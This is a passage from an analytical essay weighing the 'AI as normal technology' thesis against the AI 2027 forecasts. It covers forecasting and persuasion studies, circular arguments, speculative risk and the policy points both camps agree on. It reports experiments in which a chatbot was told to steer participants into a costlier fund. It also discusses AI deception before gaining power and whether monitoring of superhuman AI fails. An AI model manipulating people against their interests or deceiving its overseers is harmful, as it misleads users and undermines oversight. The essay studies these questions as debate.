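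None of these contests tests geopolitical forecasting alone. The Metaculus questions range from elections and wars to Tesla's deliveries, and bots did relatively better in spring on questions with numerical answers. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes closer by comparing experts' forecasts of political events with those of three AI systems, but it covers only six main events, too few to separate skill from luck. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Governments often need answers to these questions most.

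The forecasting prediction stands as worded. Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and so far it has roughly equalled them. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, treats the two predictions as falsified or soon to be, which is premature for this one. But AI would also equal people for a time if it were on its way to surpassing them. Alexander, who contributes to the AI Futures Project, called the prediction "a great test case" in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in Astral Codex Ten in July. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. If the bots' scores stay near zero until 2028 while AI improves at other things, irreducible error will be a much more convincing explanation than it is now.

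### Persuading people against their own interest

The other half of the prediction, about persuasion, has fared worse. It applies only when the human persuaders are trained and the people they persuade act against their own interest, rather than just change their minds.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, come closest to meeting all three. They had participants set up a savings plan and choose between two funds that followed the same imaginary share index but charged different fees. One fund took less from each payment but more at the end. The choice is hard because the better fund depends on the size of the payment. Suppose the first fund takes 1 from each payment and 10% at the end, while the second takes 5 from each payment and 5% at the end. Without any growth, a payment of 50 leaves 44.10 in the first fund and 42.75 in the second, while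 a payment of 100 leaves 89.10 in the first and 90.25 in the second. Both funds grow at the same rate, so the market's performance doesn't affect which is better for a given payment.

Some participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote one of the funds. When it promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose that fund rose by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. When it promoted the worse one, the share choosing the better fund fell by 29.3 points. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a stake in their choice made no measurable difference. Human advisers were less effective, even though they earned a commission if they succeeded. The bank's chatbot steered 13.6 points more people away from the better fund than they did.

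Those advisers were amateurs, but in an exploratory part of the experiment Greubel and colleagues used people who said they worked as financial advisers, and the gap narrowed but did not close. This is evidence against the prediction, though financial advisers train to give advice, not necessarily to mislead. The participants also didn't know they were choosing the worse fund, and it is easier to talk someone into a mistake about fees than into knowingly giving up something they value.

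Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, chose much stronger human opponents. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, they compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, political canvassers and champion debaters. AI was more persuasive than the experts. This comparison meets the condition about training better than the fund experiment does. However, the headline result concerns persuasion in general, not persuasion against the listener's interest. It also covers only typed conversation, where a canvasser can't use his voice or face.

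The design of these experiments can favour one side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and GPT-5 argued for randomly assigned answers. In 48% of trials the people had to argue against their own first answer, and they may argue less well for something they think is false. The researchers also dropped the six questions on which the model had most often given in, which would make AI look more persuasive than it is across all questions. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes self-interest explicit. Participants earn a dollar for choosing the policy that is best for them, and the persuader earns a dollar for talking them out of it. But the persuaders were recruited from an online panel, and participants had only a dollar to lose.

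On an ordinary reading, the prediction about persuasion has probably failed for short, low-stakes typed conversations. Nobody has compared AI with a skilled fraudster who spends months winning a victim's trust. Researchers could hardly run that experiment ethically, so the strongest version of the prediction may remain untested.

Irreducible error is a weaker reason to expect a limit on AI's ability in persuasion than in forecasting. A forecaster can't change the chance that a candidate will win, so the randomness of the election limits how accurate any forecast can be. But a persuader can change the chance that a listener will agree. Some listeners would refuse whatever they were told, which limits persuasion too, though that limit could be far above what the best human persuaders achieve.

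## Do the sceptical arguments assume their conclusion?

Critics of the sceptical arguments often object to the logic before the evidence. They complain that sceptics assume AI will stay limited, or stay a tool, and then conclude that its effects will be modest. Such an argument can be valid and still give people who doubt the premise no reason to change their minds. The charge has three common versions, which apply to different people.

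### Holding AI's ability fixed

One version concerns forecasts that start from what AI can do now:

1. AI's economic effect depends on which tasks it can do.
2. At present it can do only a modest share of the economy's tasks.
3. That share will hardly grow during the period of the forecast.
4. Therefore AI's effect in that period will be modest.

Anyone who expects transformative AI expects the share to grow, so the forecaster needs a separate reason for thinking that it won't.

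Acemoglu is partly open to this charge, because he applied ratings of AI's abilities from 2023 to a whole decade, but he states this assumption and gives reasons for it. The charge applies much more to people who quote his 0.66% figure without its conditions as proof that AI cannot transform the economy. It does not apply to Chollet, who described only what AI can do today, or to Jones and Tonetti, who tried several values for the share of tasks that AI never reaches.

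The AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI must learn many jobs through slow experience in the real world. It says this amounts to "an assumption that future AIs cannot become more data-efficient than current AIs". ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a data-efficient system might learn a lot about society from them.

The charge is only partly fair. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons that do not depend on how fast AI learns. Much of what a company's employees know is not written down. Firms and patients may refuse to share private data. A government has to try an economic policy on people to find out whether it works, and societies will not allow many such trials at once. But a capable new employee faces most of these obstacles too, and is usually useful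 within months. They are good reasons to expect some delay, but not decades of it.

### If methods improved without limit

Narayanan and Kapoor reply more generally that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". They also accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, so they can hardly be assuming that those capabilities stay fixed.

Suppose an economic change needs five years of invention, five years of product development, and twenty years of diffusion. If invention took no time, the change would still take 25 years, as long as the length of the other two stages did not depend on what was invented. But if the invention is an AI system that can build the products and do much of the reorganising, product development might take one year and diffusion four. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore assuming that greater AI ability does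 little to shorten the later stages, not that AI's ability stays the same.

They defend this assumption in the September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. A law that requires a doctor's signature is one example. But "and should be" adds a recommendation to a prediction, and people may fail to keep a limit that they ought to keep, especially if a competitor has dropped it.

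Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people will still have work is more open to the charge of assuming its conclusion. They argue that once machines take over a task it becomes cheap, and people move on to other tasks, some of them new. This has happened with every earlier machine, but it can continue only if there are tasks that people do better than AI, which the other side doubts. Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded the point for "strong AGI", their term for systems that match the best humans at learning and adapting. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agreed that such systems would necessarily be better than people at shifting to new tasks.

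### Comparing AI only with tools

Another version of the charge concerns the choice of a reference class:

1. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change the economy.
2. AI is a technology of the same kind.
3. Therefore AI will take decades to change the economy.

Someone who thinks AI could do the work of the engineers and managers who redesigned the factories will deny that it is the same kind of technology as the one the factories adopted, so the history of the factories cannot change that person's mind.

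Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that the similarity is an assumption. They expect the usual patterns of diffusion to apply to AI "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". This starting point is reasonable and not circular, because evidence could overturn it. It would become circular if they also relied on the assumption to interpret the evidence.

They nearly describe this problem themselves. They write that a worldview's assumptions, vocabulary and interpretations of evidence reinforce each other, and they use their own as an example. They strongly disagree that people have adopted generative AI rapidly, and this strengthens their assumption that it spreads as earlier technologies did. But their judgement relies on how many hours people spend using AI. Someone who expected AI to work mostly without people would care much less about those hours, and could read the same surveys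 as evidence of rapid adoption.

The charge applies most clearly to writers who expect AI to take forty years because electricity did, but not to David and Wright, who warned against such predictions. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, partly avoids it by comparing language models with markets and bureaucracies instead of machines. But markets and bureaucracies also work through people, so the comparison cannot show what AI would do if it no longer needed people.

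Forecasters who judge a new technology only by comparing it with past ones will always miss the first one that has larger effects than any before it. A forecaster in 1750 who compared the steam engine only with earlier inventions would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution. They would have been right about nearly every other invention of the century, which is why the method remains popular.

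### A definition that fits every outcome

Some critics think the word "normal" is so broad that it excludes nothing. In its plainest form, the argument they object to is:

1. A technology is normal if it affects society only when people deploy it.
2. AI will affect society only when people deploy it.
3. Therefore AI is a normal technology.

This conclusion is compatible with no economic growth at all and with growth of 30% a year. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to it in their guide, since they call the core of their thesis "a very weak claim". They also write that powerful technologies have always had unpredictable social effects, and give AI companions and "AI psychosis" (delusions linked to chatbots that flatter their users) as examples that surprised most observers. On this account, even a severe shock from AI would be normal. They say they would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology",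 but that title would not have signalled their opposition to treating AI as an exception. A reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell expected the actual title to lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

The label "singularity" can be applied as broadly as "normal". Farrell quotes a 2010 essay in which Shalizi argued that the singularity had already happened and that we call it the Industrial Revolution. Shalizi's checklist was technology that grew exponentially and unpredictably, a disorienting change in human life, and vast inhuman systems for processing information, by which he meant markets and bureaucracies. If the nineteenth century counts as a singularity, and a technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution counts as normal, the two labels differ little in meaning.

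Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they derive predictions from a causal model, including predictions about political forecasting and about slow adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. These predictions could turn out to be false, so their full view is testable.

The argument goes wrong when people defend the weak claim but draw conclusions from the strong one. AI must be deployed before it has effects, but governments can manage without drastic measures only if deployment is slow or gentle enough for them to react. This version of the charge does not apply to Acemoglu, because he committed himself to a numerical estimate.

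### "Unless and until"

In his July 2026 keynote in Seoul, Narayanan said the normal technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through recursive self-improvement. This is more cautious than what he and Kapoor wrote in 2025. In their essay, they applied the argument to methods that improve arbitrarily fast, and in their guide, they said the thesis was true "even in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement".

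The condition is a large concession, because the AI Futures Project's central claim is that recursive self-improvement will begin within a few years. If the framework holds only until then, it does not contradict that claim, and neither side can use the history of electricity to decide whether the claim is true. The question becomes whether AI can do AI research, and the shadow evaluations are better evidence on that than how factories adopted electricity.

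But the condition does not imply that recursive self-improvement will happen, or that it would transform the economy quickly if it did. The opposite view can still be false even if a framework stops being reliable.

The word "discontinuity" is also a problem, because the AI Futures Project does not predict one. It expects smooth growth that becomes extremely steep, like the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but "you still wouldn't want to ski down". If the speed of AI research doubled every year, no single year would show a discontinuity, but after ten years research would be about a thousand times as fast. Read literally, Narayanan's condition would never be met. It would be more useful as a threshold, such as a tenfold increase in the speed of AI research within two years.

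### The charge in reverse

People who predict rapid transformation can assume their conclusion too:

1. AI will become better than people at every task.
2. Every obstacle to AI's effects is a task that a sufficiently capable system could do.
3. Therefore AI will remove the obstacles, and society will change fast.

The AI Futures Project supports the first premise with two long forecasts, one of when AI will start to improve itself and the other of how far that will take it. It offers much less support for the second. It writes that companies with superintelligence could use it to overcome bottlenecks, "like influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". Kapoor and colleagues complain in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people who think this way expect superintelligence to transform society by "obliterating downstream bottlenecks".

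Some obstacles are tasks that people do slowly, such as writing a permit application. Others are conflicts, such as when a company uses AI to lobby for a new power station and the neighbours use AI to oppose it. Better AI may not speed up the decision in such a case. Other obstacles are waiting times, as in drug trials. Superintelligence might find a way around some of these, but anyone who says that it must, because it is superintelligent, is assuming the conclusion in their definition of superintelligence.

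The blogger theahura argues that AI will leave no jobs for people. If AI does everything better than people, and whoever does a job better ends up doing it, then AI takes all the existing jobs. Any new jobs that result go to AI for the same reason. He accepts that the debate depends on whether AI will do everything better, and he thinks each side's conclusion is almost tautological once it has answered that question.

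This understates the importance of his other premise, because the better worker does not always do the job. Suppose that in an hour one computer can produce research worth $1,000 or bookkeeping worth $50, while a person can produce bookkeeping worth $25 and no research. As long as computers are scarce, their owners will use them for research and leave the bookkeeping to people, even though computers are twice as productive at it. Economists call this comparative advantage. It gives workers little protection in the long run, because if the price of an hour of computing falls to $1, a person's hour of bookkeeping is worth only fifty cents. But the result still depends on the supply and price of computers as well as on ability. Laws and customers' preferences can also keep people doing a job.

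In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay called *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it suggests that a person can be right about what AI will be able to do and still predict its effects badly.

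### Who has to prove what

Each camp tends to treat its own view as the default. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should count as similar to past technologies until somebody shows otherwise. A supporter of their essay, writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly, complains that the idea of unprecedented AI has already shaped investment and government policy, and asks what follows if that idea is wrong. Theahura thinks the burden of proof once lay with people who expected AI to do more, and has now moved to those who say it can't. He also proposes automating almost any task by paying enough people to record themselves doing it and training the next model on the recordings.

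He is right that sceptics have less excuse than in 2020 for treating each new ability as impossible until somebody demonstrates it. But a long run of successes does not show that AI will succeed at everything. His method suits tasks that many people do in much the same way. It is less promising for choosing a research question, because few people do that well and a recording would leave out most of their thinking.

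For a forecast, it is usually more helpful to ask how far the evidence should change someone's estimate than who has the burden of proof. Suppose a person puts the odds of transformative AI by 2040 at 1 to 9, a chance of 10%. She then learns of a result that is three times as likely if transformative AI is coming as if it is not. Her odds should rise to 3 to 9, a chance of 25%. A result that is equally likely either way should not change them. On this approach neither side wins by default, and two people who start with different odds can still agree on how strong a piece of evidence is.

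Decisions are different, because somebody has to bear the consequences of a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to require, say, a licence for training AI models. The principle concerns the use of power, so a person could accept it and still think catastrophe quite likely. The AI Futures Project asks whether Narayanan and Kapoor's own wish to prevent AI from entrenching discrimination would pass the same test.

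### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor also sort risks by the kind of uncertainty involved. They call a risk "speculative" if we do not know whether the true risk is zero and could find out through research. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk by this definition. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk. When an analyst puts its chance in the next decade at 10%, the number mostly reflects events that have not happened yet, so more measurement would not help much.

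Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment, the danger that an advanced AI system will act against its makers' intentions and cause a disaster, as a speculative risk. In the standard thought experiment, a system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that nobody would give such a system that much power. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some quickly, they argue, people would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. They regard deception, in which a system behaves well only until it has power, as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI.

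Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but AI risk has neither a useful reference class nor a precise model. The estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more. They therefore reject policies based on multiplying such a probability by the size of the harm.

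The AI Futures Project objects that the distinction is incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. An all-knowing observer would give each event, nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, a probability of either zero or one. The project also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, although there is no precise model of that either.

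The distinction is better than this objection allows, because some uncertainty does shrink with research and it is useful to know which. But AI risk involves both kinds. Researchers may be able to find out whether a training method tends to produce deceptive systems, while nobody can now measure how carefully companies will use those systems in 2035. More importantly, the distinction has nothing to do with how large a risk is. Astronomers kept observing the asteroid YR4 even though its true risk might have been zero, and if the estimate had risen, governments would have had to consider acting before they were certain.

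Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend doing nothing about speculative risks, and the AI Futures Project admits that it is inferring their advice. Its second objection is that anyone who does conclude we should do nothing about such risks would be treating great uncertainty about a danger as certainty that there is none.

### "Growthers" and "base-raters"

The project's main example is Tyler Cowen's Bloomberg Opinion column of 3 March 2020, *How fast will the new coronavirus spread*. Cowen divided people into two camps, one of which, the "growthers", looked at the curve of cases. Some scientists thought that cases were doubling about every seven days, and at that rate a hundred cases become more than a hundred thousand in ten weeks. Cowen found growthers most common among people trained in mathematics, finance and technology.

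"Base-raters" asked how often such a thing had happened before. Severe pandemics had been rare in recent years, and the SARS and Ebola outbreaks had largely petered out. They accepted that cases were growing exponentially but thought the worst outcomes unlikely, "even if they cannot exactly say why". Cowen noted that Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting often favours base rates, since most of the world does not change very quickly, but that forecasters relying on them would have missed the financial crisis of 2008 and the election of Donald Trump. He did not say which camp was right, but admitted that his concerns were rising.

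The growthers were right about COVID-19, and the AI Futures Project thinks people who set aside speculative risks are making the same mistake as those who disagreed with the growthers. It anticipates the objection that it picked a convenient case, and mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. It says it is only asking people to use the best tools they have for making decisions under uncertainty.

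The comparison supports taking steep curves seriously, but it helps less in predicting AI's effects. Each new case of COVID-19 was a sick person, so the growing quantity was itself the harm. In AI, the steepest curves are for computing power and test scores, and the dispute is about how these affect society. Base-raters could also have reached the right answer with a better reference class. Few new viruses cause a pandemic, but the share must be much higher among those that have already reached several countries and double every week. Cowen, who leaned towards the growthers in 2020, now expects human bottlenecks to slow AI's effects.

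### Preparing for something that may not happen

Someone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely can still have good reason to prepare for it. Suppose a precaution costs $10 and would prevent $200 in losses if transformative AI arrived. To a sceptic who gives that a 10% chance, the precaution is worth $20, twice its cost. It would stop being worthwhile only if she put the chance below 5%. A writer for Quartz makes the same point, noting that regulators test banks against crises that may never come and that cities have earthquake codes even though there might not be an earthquake for decades.

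Doubt still affects which precautions to choose. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI is a normal technology. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies would reduce competition and leave everyone exposed to the same faults. If such a measure also did 30 units of damage in the nine out of ten cases where AI stays normal, its expected damage would be 27, and the sceptic should reject it.

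The policy proposals in "AI as Normal Technology" allow for the possibility that its forecast is wrong. The paper divides measures to build resilience into four groups and says that three would help whatever happens, including measures such as protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up early warning systems. The fourth group, which includes promoting open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing this group cautiously and being ready to change course.

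In July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives signed a statement, reported in CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026), urging governments and businesses to prepare at once for a change that could exceed the Industrial Revolution and happen far faster. According to Görgen's *The world must decide how to govern AI* (2026), Stanford's Digital Economy Lab organised the four-sentence statement, and 16 of the signatories are Nobel laureates. Someone who thinks such a change improbable could also sign, because the statement claims only that it "could" happen. The statement is therefore good evidence that experts take the possibility seriously, but not that most of them expect it.

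Acting as if transformation were certain also has drawbacks. Narayanan told his audience of AI researchers that people who expect AI to replace them may rush to build wealth and neglect their skills. If AI turns out to amplify human work, they will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to learn. He did not weigh this against the opposite mistake of spending years on a skill just before AI makes it worthless. A cautious person might guard against both mistakes by saving some money and learning something useful.

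### What the two camps agreed

The joint statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some of its authors looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote the first draft, and they published the statement that November.

In the statement, Kapoor and colleagues agreed that AI is normal until strong AGI exists, and would not be normal if strong AGI came within the decade. They also agreed on several forecasts. They thought AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team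 agreed with this last forecast "only barely". At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035, all later than their medians when they published their scenario in April.

The forecast about benchmarks has held up well, since AI has already saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 looks less likely to hold up, because by late 2026 AI was already helping to prove famous conjectures.

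They also agreed on policy. They consider alignment, making AI systems behave as people intend, unsolved, and think nobody should rely on it as the only defence. They would not let present AI systems control nuclear weapons, data centres, companies or government decisions. They want developers to be open about safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and governments to employ people who understand the technology. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but that it would be dangerous, and possibly catastrophic, if a company's AI improved very rapidly in secret.

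The two groups agree on a lot even though they expect very different futures, so much of what happens before 2029 will not show which group is right.

### Where their predictions differ

The table lists observations that could distinguish between the two views. Most come from the joint statement, and the rest come from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and the AI Futures Project's reply.

| Observation | Narayanan and Kapoor | The *AI 2027* team |
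|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI in use by late 2035 | No | More likely than not |
| AI that reliably handles errands such as booking travel | Probably takes much longer than ten years | Plausible by 2030, probable by 2035 |
| Progress after AI takes over AI research | Held back by outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data | Accelerates dramatically |
| Jobs after AI beats experts on benchmarks | People outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years | Benchmarks are a better guide to what AI can take over |
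| AI alone against skilled people using AI | AI alone pulls far ahead in few real tasks | AI alone eventually pulls far ahead |
| Companies that deploy AI carelessly | Usually lose business | Can set the pace for everyone |
| Auditing and monitoring of far more capable AI | Keep working | Fail as AI becomes superhuman |

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as evidence that careless companies do worse. Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. But a crash is easy to trace to the car that caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media companies have suffered much less for the harms people blame on them, because those harms are hard to trace. To test whether careless companies do worse in general, one would have to look at industries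 where an AI system's mistakes stay hidden for years.

The prediction about strong AGI has a deadline, but it covers only deployed systems. If a company built strong AGI in 2033 and kept it in the laboratory, Narayanan and Kapoor could say their view had not failed. They could even treat the delay as support for their claim that deployment is the slow part. The *AI 2027* team would see the same event as the start of what it had predicted.

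According to a contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan apparently admitted earlier that he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. That period is nearly over. Nobody seems to have specified what "fairly general-purpose" means, so the two camps could easily disagree about whether the same assistant meets the test.

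The most informative thing to observe would be how fast AI progresses after it takes over AI research, because the two sides make opposite predictions about this and the answer could come within a few years. Outsiders can observe it only if AI companies disclose how much of their research AI does and how fast their best unreleased models are improving. In the joint statement, both camps asked for information about the latest AI capabilities to reach the public quickly, and said they were working together on measures to distinguish between the futures they predict.
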